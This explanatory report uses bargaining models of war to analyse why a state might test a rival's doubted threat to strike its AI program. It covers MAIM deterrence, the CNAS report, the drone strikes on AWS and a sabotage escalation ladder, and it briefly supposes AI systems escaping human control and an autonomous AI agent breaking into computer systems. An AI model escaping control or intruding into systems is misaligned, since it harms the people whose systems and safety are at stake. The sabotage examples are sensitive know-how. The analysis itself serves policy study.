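# Why a rival would test a doubted threat to strike its AI program

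## Threats to strike an AI program and what testing one means

A government that fears a rival's progress in artificial intelligence can try to slow it by denying the rival advanced chips, negotiating limits, or threatening force. Threatening force is easy, but carrying out the threat could mean war, so the rival has reason to doubt that the government would follow through. A rival in doubt can comply, or it can push ahead to see whether the government strikes. Bargaining models of war imply that pushing ahead can be reasonable, and that it sometimes leads to war even when neither side has made a mistake. There is no known case of one AI power testing another's threat in this way, so the evidence comes from theory, experiments, simulations, and crises over other matters.

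Suppose two states have advanced AI industries, and the first announces that it will bomb data centers in the second if any laboratory there trains a model with more than a stated amount of computing power. This report calls the state that makes the threat the enforcer and the state whose program is under threat the target. A strike is a military attack on AI facilities. The term does not cover cyberattacks or sabotage, which carry different risks.

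The target's leaders do not know whether the enforcer would carry out the strike. A strike could bring retaliation, lost trade, and perhaps a wider war. The enforcer's resolve is its willingness to accept those consequences. Its own leaders know that resolve better than anyone else, and the target cannot verify it. Political scientists call this kind of knowledge private information. Asking the enforcer would not help, because one unwilling to risk war would give the same answer as one ready to strike.

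Suppose the target authorizes a training run ten percent over the limit. Its engineers want the model, and its leaders also want to see what the enforcer does. That second purpose makes the run a test, meaning a step forward in the program taken partly to learn whether the threat is real. The threat was a bluff if the enforcer would never have carried it out. If the enforcer does strike, the target learns that the threat was real, but it loses a data center and may end up in a war.

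### Why a state would threaten a rival's program

The fears behind such threats mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, argue that AI progress could upset the balance of power between nations, for instance by giving one of them a decisive military advantage. Other states, they argue, might interfere before that happens. An attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later is called a preventive attack.

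A second motive is fear of an accident. Barnett and Scher expect that humans would by default lose control of a superintelligence built in the near future, and that extinction would probably follow. A government that agreed would want to stop a rival's project even if it completely trusted the rival's intentions, because the accident would harm other countries too.

Analysts disagree about how much is at stake. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lead author and former White House official Jacob Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state that had AGI would still need to apply it to valuable tasks at a competitive cost, which might sometimes be unworkable. If he is right, an enforcer has less reason to risk a war over a training run. The target's leaders can read the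 same argument but cannot be sure whether the enforcer's leaders accept it.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed in March 2025, is a system of deterrence based on these motives. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because neither would survive the retaliation. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers, and the case for MAIM depends on the claim that such projects are relatively easy to sabotage. Its advocates present it partly as a description of the situation AI powers are already in. They also recommend keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors and using AI to strengthen a state's own economy and military. Critics doubt that rivals would believe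 such threats, and defenders reply that even an uncertain threat can deter.

Barnett and Scher examine a similar arrangement called Threat of Sabotage. They think the threat alone might keep AI progress slow, but they are unsure the arrangement would be stable and rate its risk of war as high. The arrangement requires AI projects secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and other non-state actors, but open enough for rival governments to monitor and disrupt their progress. In 2025, when frontier training took many thousands of advanced chips, they judged that rivals could probably see and sabotage such projects, but warned that this could change. They left open whether security in the main projects would settle at the required level.

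### How far such threats have gone

Stokes's report, which came out on August 27, 2026, brought the idea of an American strike into the news, but its executive summary does not mention missiles or bombs. In one of the summary's nine recommendations, CNAS advises policymakers to hold a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

Journalists quote passages from the body of the report that go further. In TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes considers sabotage through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and says cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He lists "kinetic attacks, meaning destroying things with missiles and bombs" last, as the most dangerous option and the most likely to escalate. A Bulgarian article, Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, also reports him saying that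 a military could bomb data centers with conventional munitions, and that doing so would cross a threshold the United States and China have never crossed. Stokes describes a strike in these passages as a last resort and does not call for one, so the TechRadar headline overstates them. TechRadar also reports that he treats AGI as inevitable, but the report's introduction assumes AGI for the sake of analysis and takes no position on whether it will come.

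At an online event on the day of publication, Stokes said that agencies including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. This work matters for resolve as well as readiness, because a government that has never thought through when it would intervene may not know how much it would risk, and a rival is unlikely to know any better.

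The Chinese press responded angrily. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, wrote that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism". It noted that both countries have nuclear weapons and said China would not let "this fantasy" succeed, but did not indicate what China would do. On the news site Guancha, 观察者网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) similarly called the proposal extremely reckless, because it used a hypothetical technology to justify attacking Chinese civilian infrastructure and so pushed a technological contest toward a shooting war. Neither article commits the Chinese government to anything. According to Dir.bg, Stokes does not analyze China's probable response to a bombing, which leaves the largest potential harm from a strike unestimated.

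A think tank's list of options is also very different from a government's threat. Global Times had good reason to cite an official American threat to strike Chinese AI facilities, but it cited none. It worried instead that ideas like these might later become official policy as people move between think tanks and government. The omission is only indirect evidence that no official threat had been made, and it cannot rule out one made elsewhere or in private.

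Data centers have already come under military attack, though for another reason. On March 1, 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit sites belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. According to the company's account in AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), drones directly struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and one that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from fire suppression. Amazon designs each region to survive the loss of one zone. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the attack took two of the three zones in the Emirati region offline, and several large banks reported disruptions.

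Early on, AP judged the disruption localized and limited, but it proved lasting. In September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) described the Emirati and Bahraini data centers as still offline, and *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that some customers' data was permanently lost. Iran may have added to the damage in the meantime. In July, its Revolutionary Guard announced a second attack, with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026), but the claim is Iran's own.

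The Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain site in March because AWS hosts American military workloads there. AWS declined to comment. Iran was already at war, and its stated aim had nothing to do with holding back anyone's AI research. The episode is therefore good evidence that drones can disable a large data center, but poor evidence about whether a state at peace would attack a nuclear power to stop a training run. The Gulf sites were also politically easier targets than the ones a MAIM-style threat would concern. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes data centers as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable, which is true anywhere. But most American and Chinese data centers will be on home soil, and *Data Center Warfare*, from West Point's Modern War Institute, says this protects them from all but the most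 aggressive strategic attacks. A target government in Beijing or Washington would have little doubt that the enforcer could hit a data center, but it might well doubt that the enforcer would risk doing so.

While commentators discussed strikes, the US and Chinese governments opened talks. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. After their September summit in Washington, the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry also expected a round in November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. On November 11, the Russian state outlet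 Sputnik quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue existed and that the two countries were establishing the channel (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). It is unclear whether the November round had met by then.

The agenda looks narrow. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that a typical trigger for a warning would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. A working channel could help an enforcer tell an accident in the target's laboratories from a deliberate step forward. But the public accounts include no promise about strikes, and a bluffer could send a warning over a hotline as easily as make one in a speech.

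### What a target could do as a test

There is no recorded case of a rival testing a threat to strike its AI program, so the possible tests have to be inferred from what such a program consists of. The most obvious is a larger training run. It uses thousands of chips at sites that are hard to hide, so the enforcer would probably notice. The target needs the enforcer to notice, because a step the enforcer never sees can't show whether it would carry out the threat.

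A target could instead move toward automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. An enforcer might fear this more than any single training run, since each generation could speed up work on the next. This shift would also be harder to detect, because the work would change while the buildings and chips stayed the same. If the enforcer then did nothing, the target could not tell whether the enforcer was unwilling to strike or didn't know about the shift.

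Dispersing or hardening facilities reduces what a strike could achieve, though it doesn't directly make the models more capable. A target might begin this work to see whether the enforcer acts before it is finished. Commercial sites could be dispersed and hardened much further. AP notes that the zones of an AWS region are all within 100 kilometers of one another, and that their guards, fences and cameras are meant to keep out intruders, not missiles.

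The target could also refuse inspections that an agreement or an ultimatum had called for, which takes no engineering. The enforcer might then have to rely on outside signs, and could mistake the refusal for evidence of a breakthrough. CNAS cautions that the arrival of AGI might be neither a single event nor observable, and urges Washington to develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems.

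Each of these acts is a test only if the target wants to learn from the enforcer's response, and the enforcer cannot observe that motive. Companies also train larger models for profit, and operators also spread their data centers out to guard against power failures.

Defiance can look identical to testing. A state that is testing believes a strike is possible but uncertain, and would hold back if it knew the bombs were coming. A defiant state expects the strike and proceeds anyway. Its leaders may think an AI lead is worth the loss of some data centers, or fear losing office if they give way. They may also believe the enforcer will attack whatever they do. (A state certain that the threat is a bluff is not testing either, since it has nothing left to learn.) An enforcer that misjudges which kind of state it faces will choose the wrong remedy. Proof of resolve gives a testing state a reason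 to stop, but a defiant state already expects the strike. If a defiant state expects an attack even if it complies, the enforcer would have to convince it that compliance would keep it safe.

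## The case that a doubting target should push ahead

The argument that a government should sometimes push ahead when it doubts a threat, even though the threat might be real, comes from a theory about why wars happen. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so two governments that could foresee how it would end could agree on that outcome in advance and avoid the fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) argued that sensible leaders can fail to reach such a deal partly because each side has private information and reasons to lie about it.

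### Why a deal exists and why states can miss it

In Fearon's simplest example, two people are dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, so both are better off with any split that gives each more than $30. Each person's share can then fall anywhere between $30 and $70. Fearon calls this $40 gap the bargaining range, and it equals the total cost of the fight.

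The same reasoning applies to a dispute over an AI program. The possible outcomes run from 0, where the program stops at the enforcer's preferred limit, to 1, where it has no limit. If the two states fight, the target gets its way with probability p. Fighting does damage c to the target and e to the enforcer. The target expects p − c from a fight, so it would accept any settlement above that, and the enforcer would accept any settlement below p + e. Because c and e are both greater than zero, some settlement always suits both states.

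Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. Leaders must recognize that there is one true chance of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. They must also like half the prize for certain at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Finally, the issue must be divisible, which is the assumption most open to doubt for AI. A limit on computing power can be set at any level, but if superintelligence would give one state lasting dominance, the value of a limit would change sharply around the amount of computing power needed to build it. Fearon thinks states can usually bridge such gaps with money or concessions on other matters, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. An enforcer could offer to relax its chip export controls in return for a lower ceiling on training.

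Fearon gives two main reasons states can miss a deal that suits both. One is the commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself to keep a bargain once its power has grown. The other is private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. The target does not know e, the cost of war to the enforcer relative to what the enforcer cares about, which is how the model represents resolve. An enforcer with a large e will tolerate a lot, while one with a small e could go to war over a modest step. Ignorance alone would not cause a war, since the enforcer could tell the target where it stands and both would gain from avoiding the fight. But the enforcer also wants the strictest limit it can get, so an enforcer that dreads war has good reason to claim that it doesn't.

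### Why a warning leaves the doubt in place

Fearon tests this by letting the enforcer announce anything it likes, without penalty, before the target acts. Resolved and reluctant enforcers would both choose whichever words made the target push least, so the target would learn nothing from them. Fearon proves that the target makes the same demand whatever the enforcer announces, as long as it does not choose its demand at random. The overall risk of war is also the same as if the enforcer had stayed silent.

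He illustrates the problem with July 1914, when Germany was backing Austria against Serbia. On July 21 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning turned out to be real, but three days before it Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". He expected a warning whether or not Russia meant to fight, so he learned very little from hearing one.

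States also hide information. According to Fearon, the German chancellor wanted to avoid looking like the aggressor, so he did not ask Britain directly what it would do in a war. Britain's foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until July 29, by which time backing down had become harder for Austria and Germany. An enforcer planning to strike an AI program could also have reason to stay silent, because saying clearly what it would hit, and when, would give the target time to move its chips.

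A state's warning can be more credible when issuing it harms the state, or when the state expects many similar disputes and has a reputation to protect. A warning that does its sender no harm, issued in a single dispute, lacks that added credibility, so the target has to decide while still in doubt.

### When a single test is worth its risk

Start with a target that has only two choices, to carry out a forbidden training run or to hold back. Count holding back as zero. If the target goes ahead and the enforcer does nothing, the target gains G. If the enforcer strikes, the target loses L, which includes the destroyed data centers and the expected cost of any war that follows. The target believes the enforcer will strike with probability q. On average, then, the run is worth

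(1 − q) × G − q × L

and this is positive when q is below G/(G + L). That fraction is the testing threshold.

With hypothetical values of G = 10 and L = 30, the testing threshold is 10/40, or 0.25. If the target puts the chance of a strike, q, at 0.2, the run is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = +2. Leaders who care about the average result should go ahead, though if their estimate is right, they will bring on a strike one time in five. At q = 0.3, the run is worth −2, and they should hold back.

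So a target can test a threat that it takes fairly seriously, as long as it thinks the chance of a bluff is high enough for the stakes. A bigger prize raises the risk of war that the target would accept, and a more destructive war lowers it. This calculation leaves out the target's later gain from knowing that the threat was empty, which would add to G.

The threshold also depends on how bad compliance is for the target, because G and L are both measured relative to complying. Suppose the target comes to believe that complying would let other states overtake it, and that this makes compliance worse by 5. Going ahead unopposed is now 15 better than complying, and a strike is only 25 worse. The threshold rises to 15/40, or 0.375, so a 30 percent chance of a strike, which was enough to stop the target before, no longer is. An enforcer can therefore provoke a test by making compliance look worse,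 even if its threat remains just as believable.

### How far to push

Most targets could choose how far over the limit to go. A larger run is worth more if the enforcer lets it pass, but it also gives the enforcer more reason to strike. Political scientists call this the risk-return trade-off. In Fearon's model of it, one state changes the situation by as much as it likes, and the other either accepts the change or fights. The model fits a training run fairly well, since a target can start one without permission.

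Suppose the target chooses an outcome x on the scale from 0 to 1. The enforcer fights if its cost e is smaller than x − p, because it would then lose more by giving way than by fighting. The target knows p and its own cost c, but it knows only that e lies between 0 and C, with every value equally likely. Fearon solves the problem for a wide range of beliefs about e, and this one gives a particularly simple answer.

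Write d for x − p, the distance the target pushes beyond p. The chance of war is then d/C. With the remaining probability the enforcer gives way and the target gets p + d, while a war gives it p − c. Its average result is

(1 − d/C) × (p + d) + (d/C) × (p − c) = p + d − d(d + c)/C

Pushing a little further changes this average at a rate of 1 − (2d + c)/C. If c is below C, the rate starts out positive and falls to zero at d = (C − c)/2, where the average is highest. The target's best demand is then p + (C − c)/2, with a risk of war of (1 − c/C)/2, assuming that this demand is no higher than 1, the top of the scale. If c is at least C, the target does best to demand only p, and there is no war.

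The table shows the choice for p = 0.5, C = 0.4 and c = 0.2. These values are again only illustrations.

| Target's demand | Risk of war | Target's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0.500 |
| 0.55 | 12.5% | 0.519 |
| 0.60 | 25% | 0.525 |
| 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.519 |
| 0.70 | 50% | 0.500 |
| 0.80 | 75% | 0.425 |

The target could have 0.5 with no risk of war. It does best on average by demanding 0.6, which brings war one time in four, but the average gain over 0.5 is small. A demand of 0.55 captures most of that gain with half the risk of war, and gives up only about 0.006 on average. In this example, the case for a modest push is much stronger than the case for demanding the full 0.6. Leaders who were even slightly unsure of their numbers, or slightly averse to risk, would have reason to demand less than 0.6.

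A target that has more to lose takes less risk. If c rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the best demand falls to 0.55 and the risk to 12.5 percent. If c falls to 0.1, the demand rises to 0.65 and the risk to 37.5 percent. The target's chance of winning, p, doesn't affect the risk. A stronger target demands more, but the enforcer will also concede more because it expects less from a fight.

Raising C also increases the risk. With c back at 0.2, a C of 0.8 gives a demand of 0.8 and a risk of 37.5 percent. But a higher C makes the enforcer more reluctant on average and also makes the target less certain. To separate these effects, suppose the target learns that the enforcer's cost lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The average is still 0.2, as it was when the range ran from 0 to 0.4. Now the target can safely demand 0.6, because even the most resolved enforcer in that range would rather accept than fight. Demanding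 0.65 would add a 25 percent risk of war and lower the target's average result from 0.6 to about 0.56. So the target makes the same demand as before, but the risk of war drops from one in four to zero because the target knows more about the enforcer's cost.

The model leaves out much of what an AI dispute would involve. In the model, any fight settles the dispute, but an actual strike might only delay the program. The target also has only one move, but a target that took several small steps could learn something from each.

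### Lost gambles and bad reasoning

Accounts of how wars begin often say that a leader miscalculated, which can mean either that the leader reasoned badly or that the leader reasoned well but guessed wrong. In the example with a testing threshold of 0.25, suppose the target's leaders weigh the evidence properly, put the chance of a strike at 0.2, and go ahead, and the enforcer then strikes. They guessed wrong about this enforcer, but they reasoned well, and another government with the same evidence and stakes should make the same choice.

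Suppose instead that the evidence pointed to a 0.4 chance of a strike, but the leaders talked themselves into believing 0.1. The run was worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30, or −6, so they should have held back. If the enforcer strikes, the outcome looks the same from outside as in the previous case. But six times in ten the enforcer won't strike, and the leaders may then trust their own judgment more.

Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that two fully rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. If two governments disagree about who would win a war, then either one has information the other lacks, or at least one has reasoned imperfectly. When analysts study the same satellite pictures and disagree because the problem is too complicated, the second explanation applies. Fearon calls this bounded rationality and finds it entirely plausible.

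He even suspects that bounded rationality explains more disagreements about military strength than secret information does. If secrets were the main cause, leaders facing a stubborn opponent should sometimes conclude that their own chances of winning are worse than they thought. In 1995 he knew of no clear instance of this in any international crisis, but leaders very often revised their views of an opponent's resolve. This mildly supports the testing argument, which depends on leaders learning about resolve from what the other side does.

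Better evidence of an enforcer's resolve would help prevent a test if the target's leaders are reasoning well with poor information, but it may do little if they explain away the evidence they already have. A strike by itself would not show which kind of leader the enforcer had faced, so historians would need records of what the target's leaders knew and how they argued before the run.

### Whether the result depends on how states bargain

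Fearon's model gives one side a single take-it-or-leave-it move. If the war results from that rule rather than from the target's doubt, the case for testing is much weaker. Political scientists have debated this question mainly in connection with mutual optimism, the idea that wars start because both sides expect to do better by fighting than by settling.

Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), argue that this idea fails if both sides are rational. In their example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree, they can bet on who rolled higher, for a small fee. A 4, 5 or 6 is above average, but if Bob bets only on those rolls, Alice can at best tie with a 4, so she should refuse. Bob can work this out too, so he should also refuse with a 4, and then a 5 can at best tie. That leaves only sixes, and two players with sixes would pay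 the fee for a certain tie, so nobody bets. In the same way, a government with an encouraging secret report on its own army should treat the other side's willingness to fight as bad news.

The proof depends on the assumptions that war happens only if both sides choose it and that either side can always opt for a settlement whose terms do not depend on how the states behave in the crisis. Fey and Ramsay chose these assumptions to isolate mutual optimism from other causes of war. They do not claim that real crises fit the assumptions, and they say that private information may still matter in other ways.

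Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), object that these assumptions let one state impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. In their example, war is worth 1/4 to each state, and the available settlement gives one of them 4/5 and the other 1/5. The state offered 1/5 would do better by fighting, but under Fey and Ramsay's rules the other state can prevent war by choosing the settlement. Slantchev and Tarar argue that a state can avoid war only by offering terms the opponent likes at least as well as fighting. They are plainly right about threats against AI programs, because an enforcer with missiles can use them without the target's consent.

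Their own model is close to Fearon's. One state makes an offer without knowing whether its opponent is strong or weak. A generous offer satisfies either kind, while a stingy one satisfies only a weak opponent and leads to war with a strong one. The stingy offer is better when the believed chance of a strong opponent is below

(difference in strength) / (difference in strength + both sides' costs of war)

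Here the difference in strength is the strong opponent's chance of winning minus the weak one's. The threshold has the same form as G/(G + L). The gain, G, is what a stingy offer saves against a weak opponent, and the loss, L, is both sides' combined losses from a war that a generous offer would have prevented. If a strong opponent wins 75 percent of the time, a weak one wins 25 percent, and each side's losses from war are 0.1, the threshold is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The stingy offer is then a good gamble even against an opponent that is probably strong, because the losses from war are small compared with what is at stake.

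Fey and Ramsay also objected that models like this one end the bargaining too early. Once the opponent refuses the stingy offer, the offering state knows that it faces a strong opponent. It would then want to use a hotline to offer more, but the model does not let it. Slantchev and Tarar reply that a refusal may not reveal that much. If there are three possible levels of strength, a refusal rules out only the weakest. Suppose the offering state starts with a 30 percent belief that its opponent is the strongest kind and a 33 percent belief that it is the middle kind. After a refusal, the chance of the strongest kind rises to about 47 percent. With the costs above, and a middle opponent that wins half the time, the state should offer full terms only if that chance is above about 56 percent. So it would use its hotline to make another risky offer.

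Slantchev and Tarar also consider a case where the offering state can always reopen talks after a refusal. War never happens, but the offering state never concedes anything either, because it can keep its dissatisfied opponent talking forever. They find this result silly, and it would be particularly odd in a dispute over AI. A target that could stop a strike just by proposing another meeting would keep training models between meetings, and the enforcer would eventually stop attending.

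In May 2011, Fey and Ramsay's *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* dropped the assumption that either side can impose peace. It still rejected Slantchev and Tarar's conclusion that war occurs in the standard model exactly when both sides are optimistic. In that model, only one side has private information, and one state is optimistic about winning a war while the other is optimistic about having its offer accepted. Fey and Ramsay show that optimism and war no longer match exactly if the second state also has even a little private information. Once either side can start a war, they find, war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other. In their models with a fixed peaceful outcome, the possibility that one side is optimistic is enough to create some risk of war.

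Much of this argument is about what "mutual optimism" should mean, but the case for testing does not need the term. The target in the table is willing to risk war because it thinks the enforcer will probably give way, not because it is optimistic about fighting. It expects only 0.3 from a war, compared with 0.5 from a safe demand.

Fey and Ramsay's broader study, *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), has more bearing on whether a test makes sense. They looked for results that hold under every bargaining procedure in which each state remains free to reject a deal and fight. They used a theorem called the revelation principle, which implies that for any such procedure, a simpler one produces the same outcome by asking each side to report its private information under rules that give it no reason to lie. So if no procedure of this simpler kind can guarantee peace, no procedure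 can.

They find that the kind of uncertainty matters. When the states are unsure only about costs, which is how these models represent resolve, a state with low private costs of war is at least as likely to fight as it would be with high ones, under every procedure. But war is not inevitable. Suppose an arbitrator proposes 0.5 in the example from the table. The target prefers that to the 0.3 it expects from war. The enforcer also prefers it, since war would give it 0.5 minus its costs, whatever those are. Both accept without anyone having to find out how resolved the enforcer is.

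If a procedure always avoids war, an enforcer that is ready to fight cannot expect better terms than one that isn't, because the reluctant enforcer would otherwise pretend to be ready too. Fey and Ramsay show that a state benefits from its resolve only where there is some chance of war.

Doubt about strength is harder to deal with. If the states are unsure who would win, and their losses from war would be low enough, every procedure they could use carries some risk of war. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about its opponent, and Russia refused any real compromise. An AI enforcer could be in a similar position if it had found a hidden weakness in the target's data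 centers, since revealing it would let the target repair it. A target may be unsure both whether the enforcer would strike and how much damage a strike would do, so a procedure that removed only the doubt about resolve might not be enough.

Even when resolve is the only thing in doubt, the target may prefer pushing ahead to arbitration. It gets 0.5 from the arbitrator and an average of 0.525 from pushing to 0.6. Pushing lowers the enforcer's average from 0.5 to about 0.41, but the target has no reason to mind. No other procedure could guarantee peace and give the target more than 0.5. An enforcer with almost no costs of war would rather fight than accept that, and a reluctant enforcer could claim that its costs are just as low.

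A target that can move first therefore has a reason to avoid the procedures that would keep the peace. The size of this advantage depends on how much of the bargaining the target controls. Slantchev and Tarar acknowledge earlier work by Tarar and Bahar Leventoğlu, which found that some outcomes do not involve the risk-return trade-off when neither side has all the bargaining power. A real enforcer can also take the initiative, such as by striking before the run begins, so the target's leaders would be unwise to plan as though the enforcer could only respond.

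## The case that an uncertain threat still deters

A target with a testing threshold of 25 percent should hold back once it puts the chance of a strike at 30 percent, even though it still thinks the threat is probably a bluff. An enforcer can therefore deter a target without convincing it that a strike is certain. Much of the case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on this. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

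Hendrycks and Khoja answered the plan's critics in September 2025 with *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, in which they describe deterrence as shaping a rival's perception of risk. They argue that a precise warning can do this, but so can deliberate ambiguity and regular talks.

### Why a target might expect an attack

The target will fear an attack only if it thinks the enforcer has a serious reason to launch one. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this reason is survival. A state with the only superintelligence could develop weapons much faster than its rivals, and might undermine nuclear deterrence. Russia, they say, would not be reassured by American promises to use such a system peacefully. They expect the danger to come mainly through automated AI research, which could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in capability. Such research could also produce a system that nobody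 controls, so even the target's allies would have reason to object.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that the gap would grow so wide, since China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal American models. They add that governments regard training a model as normal and firing missiles at a data center as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms adapt to strategic conditions, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. That may be a fair answer about the long run, but a target deciding on its next training run cares whether the enforcer's leaders already consider such a strike acceptable.

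The enforcer must also be able to carry out its threat. Hendrycks and Khoja write that frontier data centers are too large and hot to bury easily, that laboratory security is lax, and that the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that powerful states could block it for months or years. The Iranian drone attacks in the Gulf showed that individual sites are vulnerable.

Stopping a whole national program would be harder. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, Michael Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is also skeptical, and points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11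 percent of the centrifuges it could have. If an attack corrupted a training run, the developers could return to an earlier saved version.

Oscar Delaney estimates each step of the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, with China as the enforcer and the United States as the target. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months. Together these make an attack 42 percent likely. American leaders who agreed, and who would test the threat only if the chance of attack were below 25 percent, should hold back even though they think an attack probably wouldn't come. But Delaney gives only a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down, which brings the full sequence to about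 25 percent. These are one researcher's guesses, and his 42 percent includes cyberattacks and covert sabotage as well as strikes.

High stakes also make the target keener to go ahead. If the target expects superintelligence to bring dominance, G might be 90 instead of 10. With L still at 30, the testing threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.75, and a 42 percent chance of attack no longer deters the target. MIRI's essay likewise argues that leaders who see superintelligence as their only route to long-term security will accept risks they would normally refuse. G is lower for leaders who think they could lose control of automated research, with disastrous results for their own country, but nobody knows how many leaders think so.

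### Ambiguity and the American power grid

Hendrycks and Khoja illustrate the value of ambiguity with American warnings about cyberattacks. US generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, but they have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no rival seems to want to test that threshold, and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid.

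The absence of an attack is weak evidence that the warning worked. A rival might have left the grid alone because it had no reason to black out American cities in peacetime, because it lacked the means, or because it feared an ordinary military response. Suppose an analyst initially thinks the warning is equally likely to prevent attacks or to make no difference. If an attack had only a 5 percent chance without an effective warning, a quiet period should raise her confidence in the warning from 50 to about 51 percent. If the chance had been 80 percent, her confidence should rise to about 83 percent. How much she should update therefore depends on how likely an attack was without an effective warning, which she can't learn from the quiet period.

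A rival also gives up very little in peacetime by staying far from any attack on the grid, whereas an AI developer that stayed just as far from an unclear limit might have to forgo models it could sell.

The warning also creates a problem for MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite a version of it from the 2018 US nuclear posture review to argue that China could risk nuclear war by launching even a cyberattack on an American AI project. If vague American threats can protect the grid, the same ambiguity may also deter China from attacking American data centers, at least if Washington regards those as critical infrastructure.

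Delaney gives a different example, in which the tests are visible. NATO has no bright line for when a member would shoot down a Russian jet or drone, but he thinks Russia would be more aggressive if it knew its incursions would go unpunished. This is plausible, and it suggests that an ambiguous threat can keep tests small without preventing them. American policy on Taiwan is ambiguous in another way. As MIRI's essay notes, a large-scale Chinese attack is the implicit red line, so China has a good idea of where the line is and is mainly unsure how the United States would respond. A target that doesn't know which training run would bring a strike is in a worse position, since it could cross the line by accident.

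In the bargaining model's example, more uncertainty about the enforcer's costs raised the risk of war without making the target demand less. But MIRI accepts in its essay that leaders who dislike risk might hold back even when going ahead would be better on average.

Hendrycks and Khoja also compare red lines to laws that use vague terms such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. But courts settle what such words mean, and no court could do that for the enforcer and the target. Hendrycks and Khoja say a threat to sabotage "AGI" would be too vague for a rival to know what to expect. They want governments to begin with somewhat ambiguous lines and clarify them in continuing talks.

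### The escalation ladder

If the target is still in doubt after talks, the enforcer can begin with a measure less severe than a strike. MAIM's proponents call for an escalation ladder, in which measures become increasingly severe, with chances to stop between them. Hendrycks and Khoja want the enforcer to say in advance which developments would trigger the harsher measures.

MIRI's essay sets out the steps that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had in mind:

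1. Covert sabotage disrupts the AI project without announcing who did it. Delaney's examples of unattributed sabotage include hiring criminals to cut a data center's fiber-optic cables or damage its connection to the grid.
2. Overt cyberattacks disrupt the project openly, so the target knows that a rival state is prepared to act.
3. Physical attacks destroy AI facilities. With conventional missiles, this is the strike that the earlier steps should make unnecessary.
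4. Broader hostilities threaten things the target values outside its AI program.

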